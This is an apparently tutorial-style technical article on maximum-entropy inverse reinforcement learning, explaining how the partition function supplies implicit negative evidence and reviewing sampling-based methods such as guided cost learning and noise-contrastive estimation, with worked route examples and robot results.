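# The partition function as implicit negative evidence in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

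## Why demonstrations alone do not determine a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that explains a record of someone's behavior. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behavior that maximizes it. IRL is useful when people can perform a task easily but would struggle to specify what makes a performance good. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples.

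Choosing a route through a city is a convenient example, and maximum-entropy IRL grew out of it. For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks. The traces covered more than 100,000 miles of driving, which they divided into about 13,000 trips. Each road segment is a state, and each move from one segment to the next is an action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a trip to its destination, and a demonstration is a recorded trajectory that serves as a positive example. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as the probability that a driver turns left at a particular corner. The reward is a number attached to each segment, and a trip's reward is the sum over its segments. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers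 trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors, and they built the reward from 22 counts, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns.

A learner could also skip the reward and copy the drivers directly through behavioral cloning, which is supervised learning of the demonstrated action in each demonstrated state. This takes little compute because it needs no simulated driving. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) takes the route problem to a worldwide road network with about 200 million states and gives two reasons for preferring a reward there. Errors in a cloned policy compound, so its shortfall can grow with the square of the trip's length. A policy also depends on the destination, whereas one reward for each stretch of road serves every destination. The predicted driving route matched the driver's exactly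 on 50 percent of trips with the learned reward, compared with 43 percent with a reward that engineers had designed by hand.

### When every example is positive

A GPS trace records the route a driver took but does not mark any other route as bad. Suppose a learning rule only raises the reward of the demonstrated trips. If rewards have an upper limit, a function that gives every possible trip the maximum reward fits the data perfectly. If they have no limit, adding the same constant to every trip's reward always improves the fit. In either case, a sensible route to the airport can end up with the same reward as one that detours through dead ends, and a planner then cannot use the reward to choose between them.

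The same failure occurs in energy-based models, which score each item by an energy, the negative of a reward. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) describes a loss that only lowers the energy of correct answers, on the assumption that the energy of incorrect ones will stay higher. Depending on the model's design, training may instead produce a largely flat energy function. A sufficiently rigid model can avoid this, but the training objective does not ensure it.

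Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, illustrate the problem with a one-parameter model. The model is a bell curve centered on zero, with width σ, that gives each measurement x a score of −x²/(2σ²). Widening the curve improves every score, so the best σ is infinite whatever the measurements are. However, the area under a probability curve must equal one, and this requirement subtracts log √(2πσ²) from each score. The penalty grows with σ and does not depend on the data. With it included, the total score is highest when σ² equals the average of x².

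Requiring the demonstrations to be optimal, rather than merely highly rewarded, still does not determine the reward. Ng and Russell took this approach in 2000, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* identifies a key issue, degeneracy, in which a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always in this set because it makes all policies equally good. Lecture slides by Mario Martin connect this degenerate solution to the fact that the examples are all positive. Good trips alone cannot rule out a constant reward, but one trip reliably marked as worse than the others would. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behavior leaves the reward unidentified. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement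 learning* (2026) still describes IRL as ill-posed and lists the all-zero reward among the solutions. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) accepts the ambiguity and argues that a sensible definition of IRL would ask for the whole set of feasible rewards.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward never changes which route is best. But Gleave and Toyer point out that other differences do change the optimal policy, perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited. For example, two reward functions can assign the same values to every street the taxis used but different values to a neighborhood that no taxi entered.

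Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose a reward that makes the observed policy optimal and separates it as far as possible from suboptimal policies. This comparison already brings in behavior that nobody demonstrated. Later margin methods built on the same idea, and Ziebart and colleagues objected that these methods do badly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behavior both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. This situation is common because real drivers miss turns and change their minds.

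### Gold's theorem

The positive-only problem came up earlier in the theory of language learning, where E. Mark Gold asked in 1967 which collections of languages a learner could identify from examples. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) lays out the argument. A language is a set of sentences. The learner receives sentences of the target language one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, as long as every sentence of the language eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner names a language. It succeeds if at some point it names the right one and never changes its answer.

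Now take an endless chain of languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, each containing all the sentences of the one before and some more, together with a language L∞ that contains exactly the sentences found somewhere in the chain. Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in this collection. The proof constructs a sequence to defeat any given learner:

- Present sentences of L₁ until the learner settles on L₁, then sentences of L₂ until it settles on L₂, and continue up the chain.
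- If the learner keeps moving up forever, the sentences it has received are a legitimate presentation of L∞, and it never settles on L∞.
- If it jumps to L∞ while receiving sentences of some Lₙ, and stays there, go on presenting Lₙ. Its answer is too general, and nothing it receives will show this.
- If it stays at Lₙ after the sentences have begun to come from the next language up, go on presenting that larger language, which it then fails to identify.

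The jump to L∞ is the relevant case for rewards. Clark and Lappin, in *Another look at indirect negative evidence*, observe that a learner with only positive examples has trouble recovering from an overly general hypothesis, because the data never directly contradict it. A reward that is high everywhere is such a hypothesis, since it is compatible with any trip a driver could make.

Gold's theorem shows less than readers often assume. Johnson stresses that it concerns collections of languages, not the complexity of any one language, and that positive examples suffice for some infinite collections, such as one in which no two languages share a sentence. The problem arises when hypotheses are nested, because a larger hypothesis fits every example that a smaller one fits, and nothing penalizes it for being larger. A learner can therefore avoid the problem without labelled negative examples if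 it penalizes generality. Gold's setup also gives the learner no use for frequency, because a sentence that has not appeared in a million examples may still appear later. Probabilistic accounts of learning do let the learner use frequency, so much of the theorem's argument does not apply to them.

### Direct and implicit negative evidence

Direct negative evidence consists of examples marked as wrong, such as a route that a driving instructor crosses out on a map. With implicit negative evidence, which linguists call indirect negative evidence, a behavior is rarer in the data than the model predicts, and the shortfall is evidence against that behavior. Chomsky suggested in 1981 that a child might, without being corrected, rule out structures that fail to appear "where they would expect to be found."

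Clark and Lappin illustrate the idea with a child who has heard thousands of sentences such as "I am happy" and "He is happy" but never one of the form "He am happy." They divide the child's inference into two steps. The child first infers that the form has a low probability because it is absent from the data, which requires only ordinary statistical assumptions about how the examples arise. The child then infers that the form is ungrammatical because its probability is low compared with that of similar sentences, which requires an assumption about how probability relates to grammar. The comparison is necessary because a long grammatical sentence may be rarer than a short mistake.

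If a model predicts that a third of airport trips will use a certain tunnel, and only 2 of 500 do, chance is a poor explanation. But the tunnel might have been closed, so concluding that drivers dislike it requires a further assumption. A city also has so many possible routes that almost any particular one, good or bad, will be missing from the data. A route's absence is therefore informative only when compared with how often the route was expected to appear, and a learner needs a model to estimate that.

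### The maximum-entropy model

The model that Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 ties the probability of a trajectory to its reward:

p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(τ′)), summed over all possible trajectories τ′.

Here τ is a trajectory, r(τ) is its total reward, and p(τ) is the probability that a demonstrator produces it. The exponential turns any reward, positive or negative, into a positive number, and the partition function Z makes the probabilities add to one. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Under this model, demonstrators mostly choose well but occasionally make mistakes, such as missing a turn. The formula also builds in Clark and Lappin's second step, because a trajectory has a comparatively low probability exactly when it has a comparatively low reward.

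The argument for this formula starts from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Abbeel and Ng treated the expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as the miles and turns in the taxi data. Under that assumption, a learner whose average feature counts equal the expert's gets the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. But matching the averages does not determine how the learner should behave, because many distributions over routes have the same average mileage and number of turns. Some of them favor particular routes for no reason found in the data. Ziebart and colleagues chose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one, which they describe as "no more committed to any particular path than this constraint requires."

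The exponential form follows from that choice. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give the general derivation. Write f(τ) for the feature counts of a trajectory and q(τ) for the probability to be found. Maximize the entropy of q subject to two constraints: the expected value of f must equal the average in the data, and the probabilities must add to one. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, θ for the features and λ for the sum, and set the derivative with respect to q(τ) to zero. The result is

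log q(τ) + 1 − θ·f(τ) − λ = 0,

so that q(τ) is proportional to exp(θ·f(τ)). The multipliers θ, which entered only to enforce the matching, turn out to be the weights of the reward.

A small example shows what Z does to the flat reward. Suppose that three routes lead from A to B and that every recorded driver takes route 1. With equal rewards, each route has probability 1/3 and each demonstration has a log-probability of −1.10. Raising all three rewards by a hundred changes neither number, because Z grows by the same factor as each route's exponentiated reward. Lowering the rewards of routes 2 and 3 by two units relative to route 1 raises the probability of route 1 to 0.79 and the log-probability to −0.24. The fit improves only if the reward of route 1 rises relative to the rewards of the routes that drivers could have taken but didn't. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026)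 describes the same effect in terms of energy, where the partition function prevents the trivial solution of lowering the energy everywhere. In Gold's terms, generality is now penalized, since a reward that favors more trajectories leaves less probability for each.

The maximum-entropy model deliberately normalizes over whole routes rather than separately at each corner. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes join A and B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A rival model that chooses corner by corner gives one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the others, only because those two share a road. On taxi trips held back for testing, the most likely route under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure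 was 77.3 percent for the corner-by-corner model, 75.3 percent for a margin method and 72.4 percent for predicting the fastest route. The gains over the other learning methods are modest but statistically significant.

The formula is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome, as on a road map, where the same turn always leads to the same street. Gleave and Toyer show that when outcomes are random, the formula can favor reckless behavior, because it treats a lucky outcome as something the demonstrator could choose. A later variant based on causal entropy corrects this. In their experiment, Ziebart and colleagues also restricted the sum in Z to a fixed class of reasonably good routes, both for speed and to limit routes that go in circles. The only undemonstrated routes that counted against the reward were therefore ones the researchers had already judged plausible.

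### What the learner's samples are

An algorithm can compute the required sums exactly on a road map by working backward from the destination, but it usually cannot do so for a robot arm, which has continuous movements and unknown physics. Practical methods instead sample trajectories from the policy being trained. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes the resulting procedure, in which one update raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of samples from the current policy, and another improves the policy under the new reward.

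Researchers interpret these samples in four ways. In the likelihood view, they serve to estimate the partition function, and no single sample counts as good or bad. In the classification view, they are negative examples, which a classifier called a discriminator learns to tell from demonstrations. In the matching view, they are a comparison set that shows where the learner's average behavior still differs from the demonstrators'. In the unlabeled-data view, they are a mixture of successes and failures, because a learner that has improved will sometimes succeed, and labeling its successes as negative examples produces false negatives.

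All four can describe the same algorithm, but they differ on two questions. The first is when a route's absence from the data counts as evidence against it, since drivers might reject a route that none of them took, or the data might just have missed it. The second is whether contrasting the demonstrations with the learner's own behavior helps, or whether the learner would do as well by imitating the demonstrations directly.

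## The likelihood view: the partition function counts against undemonstrated behavior

The likelihood view treats reward learning as ordinary statistical estimation, in which the learner looks for the reward that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents maximum-entropy IRL this way. Undemonstrated behavior enters the likelihood only through the log partition function, log Z, which the learner estimates from samples.

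### Deriving the gradient

Let the reward depend on adjustable parameters θ. In the taxi study these were the weights on the 22 counts. In later work they are usually the weights of a neural network. Taking the logarithm of exp(r(τ))/Z and averaging over N demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_N gives the quantity to maximize:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ r(τᵢ) − log Z.

A learner increases L by repeatedly moving θ a small step along the gradient ∇L, the direction in which L rises fastest. The first term contributes the average of ∇r over the demonstrations, where ∇r(τ) records how much the reward of trajectory τ changes with each parameter. For the second term, differentiate the logarithm and then the exponentials inside Z:

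∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∇Z = (1/Z) Σ exp(r(τ)) ∇r(τ) = Σ p(τ) ∇r(τ).

The sums run over all possible trajectories, and the last step uses the definition p(τ) = exp(r(τ))/Z. The result is again an average of ∇r, but over the trajectories that the current model predicts. Therefore

∇L = (average of ∇r over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇r under the model).

In the simplest case, the learner can adjust each trajectory's reward separately. The gradient for r(τ) is then the share of demonstrations that follow τ, minus p(τ). A trajectory gains reward if it is more common in the data than the model predicts, and loses reward if it is rarer. The subtracted term comes from log Z and is the implicit negative evidence.

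When the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇r(τ) is the list of feature counts, so the gradient is the demonstrators' average counts minus the model's. Ziebart and colleagues point out that, on a road map, every local maximum of L is a global maximum, and that the two averages are equal there. There is no such guarantee when the reward is a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that the argument from maximum entropy and matched features does not apply to a nonlinear reward, although the same gradient seems to work well in practice.

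Adding a constant c to every trajectory's reward leaves L unchanged, because it raises log Z and the demonstrations' average reward by the same amount. Adding c to every road segment instead changes the likelihood, because a trip of 40 segments then gains twice as much reward as a trip of 20. From their taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues learned a fixed penalty per segment equivalent to 1.4 seconds of driving, which counts against routes made up of many short roads.

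### The positive and negative phases of a Boltzmann machine

The same subtraction appeared in neural network research more than twenty years earlier. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, described a network of units that switch on and off at random, with weighted connections between them. Each pattern of on and off units has an energy, and once the network settles into equilibrium, a pattern's probability is proportional to the exponential of its negative energy. Learning changes the weight between units i and j by

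Δwᵢⱼ = ε(pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ).

Here ε is the step size, pᵢⱼ is the probability that both units are on while a training example fixes the network's visible units, and p′ᵢⱼ is the same probability when the network runs freely with no example. Researchers later called the two measurements the positive phase and the negative phase.

The negative phase uses patterns that the network generates from its current model, not bad examples as its name might suggest. A connection weakens only if its two units are on together more often in these patterns than in the data. In a network that has learned the data perfectly, the generated patterns are as good as the training examples. They still enter the rule with a minus sign, but the positive phase cancels them exactly. The same holds for a reward learner whose behavior has become as good as the demonstrators'.

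The Boltzmann machine also had a practical difficulty that later arose in IRL. The network had to reach equilibrium before anyone could measure p′ᵢⱼ, and Ackley and colleagues called their algorithm very slow.

### A four-route example

Suppose four routes, A, B, C and D, lead to the airport, and each has its own adjustable reward, starting at 0. Every exponentiated reward is then 1, so Z is 4 and the model predicts each route on a quarter of trips. The demonstrators took A on 75 percent of trips and B on 25 percent. One gradient step of size 1 has the following effect.

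| Route | Share of demonstrations | Probability before | Gradient | Reward after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.19 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.19 |

Z is now 4.21, and the average log-probability of a demonstration has risen from −1.39 to −1.06.

Routes C and D lose reward, although nobody marked them as bad, because the model predicted each of them on a quarter of trips and no driver took either. Route B's reward stays the same, although drivers took it, because they took it as often as the model predicted. If they had taken B on only 10 percent of trips, its reward would have fallen by 0.15. A route's reward therefore rises only when drivers take it more often than the model predicts.

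After the step, B's predicted share is slightly below 25 percent because A's has grown, so the next step raises B's reward by about 0.01. As learning continues, the gap between A's and B's rewards approaches log 3, or about 1.10, where the model predicts A three times as often as B. The rewards of C and D keep falling without converging, though more and more slowly, because only a probability of zero fits data in which C and D do not appear. This would happen with either four or four thousand recorded trips, because the gradient depends only on the shares.

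Real reward functions rarely have a separate parameter for each route, and sharing parameters changes the result. Suppose the only parameter is a weight on highway driving, and that A and C use the highway while B and D do not. Highway routes make up 75 percent of the demonstrations and 50 percent of the model's initial predictions, so the gradient is +0.25 and C gains reward along with A. Learning stops when the model assigns 37.5 percent probability to each of A and C and 12.5 percent to each of B and D. C ends up ranked above B even though no driver took C. The likelihood penalizes an undemonstrated behavior only to the extent that the parameters distinguish it from demonstrated behavior.

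### Computing Z exactly

On a real road map, listing the routes is hopeless because their number grows exponentially with their length. The Pittsburgh network has more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. Ziebart and colleagues avoided the list with dynamic programming, which reuses the solutions of smaller problems:

1. Give the destination a partial sum of 1.
2. Work backward. The partial sum of a segment is its exponentiated reward times the total of the partial sums of the segments that can follow it. It covers every way of continuing from that segment to the destination.
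3. At each corner, divide each option's contribution by the total to get the model's probability of choosing it.
4. Work forward from the start with these probabilities, adding up how often the model visits each segment.

The partial sum at the starting point is Z, and the visit counts give the model's average features, which is all the gradient requires. Gleave and Toyer describe the backward pass in planning terms. The logarithm of a partial sum behaves like the value of a state in reinforcement learning, except that a soft maximum over actions, log Σ exp, replaces the usual maximum. Log Z is the soft value of the starting state, so computing it means solving a planning problem, and the learner has to do this again each time the reward changes.

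The sum can also be infinite, even when every road segment has a negative reward. If two roads continue from every corner and each segment has a reward of −0.5, each additional segment doubles the number of routes and multiplies the weight of each route by 0.61, so the total weight grows by a factor of 1.21 per segment. Ziebart and colleagues cut the calculation off at a large fixed number of steps.

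### Random outcomes

When an action can have several outcomes, the exact calculation is still possible, but the maximum-entropy formula can compare the demonstrations with behavior that no one could produce. In an example that Gleave and Toyer adapt from Ziebart's thesis, a traveler can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1 or try a shortcut. The shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100, so its average value is −49.5. The maximum-entropy formula weights each trajectory by its exponentiated reward times the probability of its outcomes. The two shortcut trajectories together have a weight of ½·exp(1) + ½·exp(−100), or about 1.36, the same as a single safe trajectory with a reward of 0.31. The −100 outcome adds almost nothing to this total, so the formula in effect treats the shortcut as if it always reached the goal, with log 2 subtracted from the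 reward. If later rewards are discounted enough relative to immediate ones, the formula favors the shortcut.

This error distorts the implicit negative evidence. The model predicts more lucky outcomes than any traveler could achieve, so successful shortcuts will be rarer in the data than in the model. The gradient will then lower the reward of success, even though the shortfall is purely bad luck.

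Maximum causal entropy IRL corrects this by taking the average over outcomes outside the exponential. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the ordinary average of the soft values of the states that may follow:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions a.

The possible disaster now counts in full, and the demonstrator's randomness extends only to the choice of actions.

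Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the original formula for random environments. They prove that, among all distributions with the required feature averages, the formula gives the one closest to the distribution that the environment's own randomness produces. This replaces the heuristic derivation from 2008 with a proper one. It does not resolve Gleave and Toyer's objection that if an event has probability ε, no policy can make the trajectories that contain it more likely than ε, so the closest distribution over trajectories may be one that no policy can produce.

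Snoswell and colleagues also found that when outcomes are random, the published dynamic programs only approximate the visit counts, and Ziebart confirmed this to them in correspondence. Their replacement algorithm is exact, handles demonstrations of different lengths, and led to better learned rewards in their experiments.

### Estimating Z from samples

Where dynamic programming is out of reach, as it is for a robot arm, the learner can estimate Z by importance sampling from trajectories it actually produces. Let q(τ) be the probability that some sampling policy produces trajectory τ. Multiplying and dividing each term of Z by q(τ) gives

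Z = Σ q(τ) · exp(r(τ))/q(τ),

which is the average of the weight w(τ) = exp(r(τ))/q(τ) over trajectories drawn from q. Dividing by q(τ) corrects for how often the sampler produces each trajectory, so a rare trajectory counts for more when it does turn up. The same weights turn the samples into an estimate of the model's average of ∇r: multiply each sample's ∇r by its weight, add up the results and divide by the total weight.

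In the four-route example, a sampler that takes every route equally often gives each sample a weight of 1/0.25 = 4, so the estimate of Z is 4, which is exactly right. If the sampler instead takes A, B and C equally often and never takes D, each sample has a weight of 1/(1/3) = 3, and the estimate is 3 however many samples the learner draws. Because all the samples have the same weight, the learner can't tell from them that a route is missing.

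The estimate also distorts the gradient. The estimated model gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, so the gradient is (+0.42, −0.08, −0.33, 0). Route D's reward stays at 0, while route B loses reward because its estimated share includes part of D's. After one step, D has the second-highest reward, ahead of B, which a quarter of the drivers chose. Unlike the exact likelihood, the estimate counts against undemonstrated behavior only if the sampler has tried it.

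If a sampler takes D once in a hundred trips, its estimate of Z is correct on average but unreliable. Each sample of D has a weight of 100, and each sample of another route has a weight of about 3. About nine in ten batches of ten samples contain no D and give an estimate of about 3, while a batch with one D gives 12.7. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) prove that a sample-based form of maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to one kind of adversarial network. They also warn that the variance of the estimate can be very high when the sampler misses trajectories with high reward. They suggest mixing the demonstrations into the samples, since training is bound to give the demonstrations high rewards.

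### Relative entropy IRL

An early sample-based method kept the sampling policy fixed. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a baseline policy, which produces trajectory τ with probability Q(τ), and look for the distribution closest to it that roughly matches the demonstrators' features. The solution has the form

p(τ) = Q(τ) exp(r(τ)) / Z.

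The learner estimates the gradient by importance sampling from any policy it can run. The probability of each random outcome cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weights. Only the action probabilities remain, and the learner knows these because it chose the policies, so the method needs no model of the environment.

Changing the baseline changes the model itself, whereas changing the sampler affects only the quality of the estimate, because the weights correct for it. With all rewards at zero, the model predicts whatever the baseline policy does. If the baseline takes route D on one trip in a hundred, the first gradient step lowers D's reward by 0.01 instead of 0.25. The baseline therefore determines how strongly a route's absence from the demonstrations counts against it. Snoswell and colleagues show that a baseline that chooses uniformly among actions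 recovers ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, provided that all trajectories have the same length.

Relative entropy IRL also takes the amount of data into account. Boularias and colleagues require the model's average features to match the demonstrators' only within a tolerance inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded trajectories. If a feature is rarer in the data than the baseline predicts but the shortfall is within the tolerance, its weight can stay at zero. The absence of left turns is therefore weak evidence against them after a handful of trips and much stronger evidence after thousands.

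The method did well in small simulated worlds. On a racetrack with 5,100 states, ten demonstrations and samples from a uniformly random driver were enough to learn a reward close to the true one. On a 50-by-50 grid where moves failed 30 percent of the time, ten random trajectories were enough. A version of maximum-entropy IRL that first had to learn a model of the grid never found the reward at the goal, mainly because the model was inaccurate. In worlds this small, random behavior provides most of what is needed to estimate Z. But a robot arm moving its joints at random will almost never fit a peg into a hole, so a fixed random sampler leaves out nearly all the trajectories that a good reward would favor.

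### Guided cost learning

The best sampler for estimating Z produces each trajectory in proportion to exp(r(τ)). Every weight is then exp(r(τ)) divided by exp(r(τ))/Z, which is Z itself, and a single sample gives the exact answer. This ideal sampler is the maximum-entropy model, and it changes with each update of the reward. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, proposed to approach it with reinforcement learning. Their name for the method refers to a cost, which is a negative reward. It repeats four steps:

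1. Run the current policy and record a few trajectories.
2. Add them to the samples from earlier rounds.
3. Update the reward with the weighted gradient.
4. Improve the policy slightly under the new reward, with a bonus for randomness, and return to step 1.

For N demonstrations τᵢ and M samples τⱼ with weights wⱼ = exp(r(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ), the gradient in step 3 is

∇L ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ∇r(τᵢ) − Σⱼ wⱼ ∇r(τⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ.

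Because the samples come from a series of policies, q(τⱼ) is the average of the probabilities that those policies give to τⱼ. Earlier methods trained a policy to convergence after every change to the reward. Here a small improvement to the policy is enough, because the weights correct for a policy that is not yet optimal for the current reward.

Retraining the policy also addresses the blind spot in the four-route example. If nothing has lowered D's reward, training the policy to maximize reward can lead it to try D. Once it does, D appears among the samples and its reward falls. This works only if the policy explores enough to find D, since otherwise it cannot learn that D's reward is high.

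Finn and colleagues tested whether the retraining matters in three simulated tasks: steering around obstacles, reaching with a jointed arm, and inserting a peg into a hole ten centimeters deep. They compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL and another method that samples from a fixed distribution, both of which they extended to neural network rewards. Guided cost learning generally did better on the harder tasks. Giving the fixed-sampler methods more samples generally did not help, as one would expect if the extra samples came from the same wrong region.

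### Mixing in demonstrations and keeping the weights

Guided cost learning shows how the likelihood view differs from treating samples as negative examples. When batches were small, Finn and colleagues had to add the demonstrations to the samples, because otherwise the objective could become unbounded, and in practice it often did.

Suppose a batch contains route A as its demonstration and routes B and C as its samples. The estimate of Z has no term for A, so the learner can improve the objective without limit by raising A's reward. If A is also among the samples, raising its reward also raises the estimate of log Z, and the gain levels off. Including A makes sense if the samples approximate a sum over all trajectories, because that sum includes the demonstrations. It would be strange if the samples were negative examples, because the learner would be marking A as both good and bad.

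Weighting the added demonstrations requires the probability with which the demonstrators produced them, which nobody knows. Finn and colleagues approximated it by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to the demonstrations. They tested the approximation on a simulated point mass moving to a target, where they knew the true distribution behind the 40 demonstrations. They compared the learned behavior with the true behavior by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, over 100 time steps. The total was 273 with the approximation and 231 with the true probabilities.

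The second detail is the weights themselves, which some earlier researchers had suggested dropping. Without them, the second term of the gradient is the plain average over the samples, so it depends on the sampler and not on the current reward. In the four-route example with a uniform sampler, every step would repeat the first one, (+0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25), and the gap between A and B would keep growing instead of settling at log 3. With the weights, the gradient for A shrinks as the model's predicted probability of A approaches 75 percent.

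The point-mass experiment showed a related failure: the behavior learned without the weights had about the right average but far too much variation. Removing the bonus for randomness from the policy's training also left the average about right, but eliminated the variation. Either error might be tolerable for a learner that needs only a typical good trajectory. Recovering the reward also requires the right amount of variation, because under the maximum-entropy model the spread of the demonstrations shows how strongly the demonstrators preferred one trajectory to another. Dropping the weights is harmless only when the policy already matches the model, since all the weights are then equal.

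### The robot tests

Finn and colleagues also tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, in two household tasks. People moved the robot's arm by hand to record between 20 and 30 demonstrations of each. In the first task, the robot placed a plate in a particular slot of a dish rack, and an attempt succeeded if the plate ended up in the slot unbroken. A hand-written reward had made the robot so forceful that it cracked a plate. In the second task, the robot poured almonds from one cup into another, which it could locate only by camera. The score was the percentage of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions. The researchers compared their method with relative entropy IRL, using the same kind of neural network reward and the same additional penalties on the reward's shape for both.

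| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy trained along with the reward | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Guided cost learning used fewer samples than the other method to learn the reward. It used 90 for the dish, compared with 100, and 75 and 130 at the two cup positions, compared with 150 at each. A larger number of samples therefore does not explain its advantage. Both methods used the same kind of reward function, so the most likely explanation is where the samples came from.

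However, the contrast between 84.7 and 10 percent overstates the difference in the learned rewards. Relative entropy IRL produces only a reward, so the researchers had to train a policy on it afterward. Guided cost learning also produces the policy it trained while learning the reward. The fairer comparison of the two pouring rewards is 34 percent with 10, which still favors the adaptive sampler but by much less. On the dish task, the gap remains 100 to 0.

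The drop from 84.7 to 34 percent shows that the pouring reward was reliable only locally, which Finn and colleagues attribute to the sampling distribution. When the policy trained along with the reward tried a bad way of pouring, the next update lowered the reward of that attempt. A new policy starting from scratch could try movements that neither the demonstrations nor the earlier samples had covered, where nothing had constrained the neural network's output. Route D is in the same position when the sampler never takes it. For the hardest tasks, Finn and colleagues concluded that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. That is good enough for imitation, but it gives up the main advantage of a reward, which is that it carries over to new situations.

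Besides the estimate of Z, two penalties also constrained the reward. The networks in the simulated tasks had between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, and the learner had only a few dozen demonstrations, so Finn and colleagues penalized rewards that change unevenly over a trajectory and rewards that fail to rise steadily during a demonstration. Without the penalty on uneven change, the simulated arm failed to insert the peg. These penalties encode the assumption that good behavior makes steady progress toward a goal, which came from neither the demonstrations nor the samples.

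### Later estimates of Z

Gleave and Toyer say guided cost learning depends on several such tricks, and they favor adversarial methods that avoid importance sampling. Some new work still starts from the sampled estimate of Z. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) want to infer an opponent's goals while the opponent is still acting, so their algorithm has to update the reward after every observation. They begin with the same weighted estimate, using samples from a controller that plans under the current reward. But the logarithm of that estimate contains a sum over all the samples, which does not split into separate terms that a learner can process one at a time.

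They instead optimize a bound on the likelihood objective. The bound is built from the difference between the average reward of the demonstrations and the average reward of the samples, and it holds if the reward and the sampling probabilities stay within fixed limits. On benchmark tasks, the resulting algorithm outperformed several leading IRL methods and converged faster. However, a plain average gives every sample the same weight. Without importance weights to correct it, the gradient matches the likelihood gradient only when the controller's behavior is close to what the current reward predicts.

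## The classification view: the learner's samples are negative examples

Importance weights can be very large, but dropping them changes the gradient. Treating the problem as classification avoids a separate estimate of Z. The learner labels each demonstration 1 and each sample 0, as if the samples were examples of wrong behavior, and trains a classifier to predict the label. The reward is part of the classifier, so improving the classification improves the reward. The method comes from statistics, where researchers used it to fit models with intractable partition functions.

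### Noise-contrastive estimation

In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) proposed fitting an unnormalized probability model by training it to distinguish data from noise. The noise can be samples from any distribution that is easy to sample and whose probabilities are known.

For trajectories, let d(τ) be the probability that a demonstrator produces trajectory τ, and q(τ) the probability that the noise source does. In an equal mixture of the two, Bayes' rule gives τ a probability of d(τ)/(d(τ) + q(τ)) of being a demonstration. Nobody knows d, so noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) puts the model's probability p(τ) in its place:

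h(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)).

Training maximizes

J = (average of log h over the demonstrations) + (average of log(1 − h) over the noise),

which is the standard logistic loss with its sign reversed. The classifier has no parameters apart from the model's, so learning to classify well means learning p.

The model is log p(τ) = r(τ) + c, where c takes the place of −log Z. Maximum likelihood cannot treat c as a free parameter, because raising it would increase the likelihood of the demonstrations without limit. In J, raising c also increases the probability the classifier gives to noise being a demonstration, which lowers the second term. In the four-route example, with all rewards at 0 and noise that takes each route equally often, h has the same value on every route. J is then highest at h = ½, which requires exp(c) = ¼, so maximizing J gives Z = 4 without summing over the routes.

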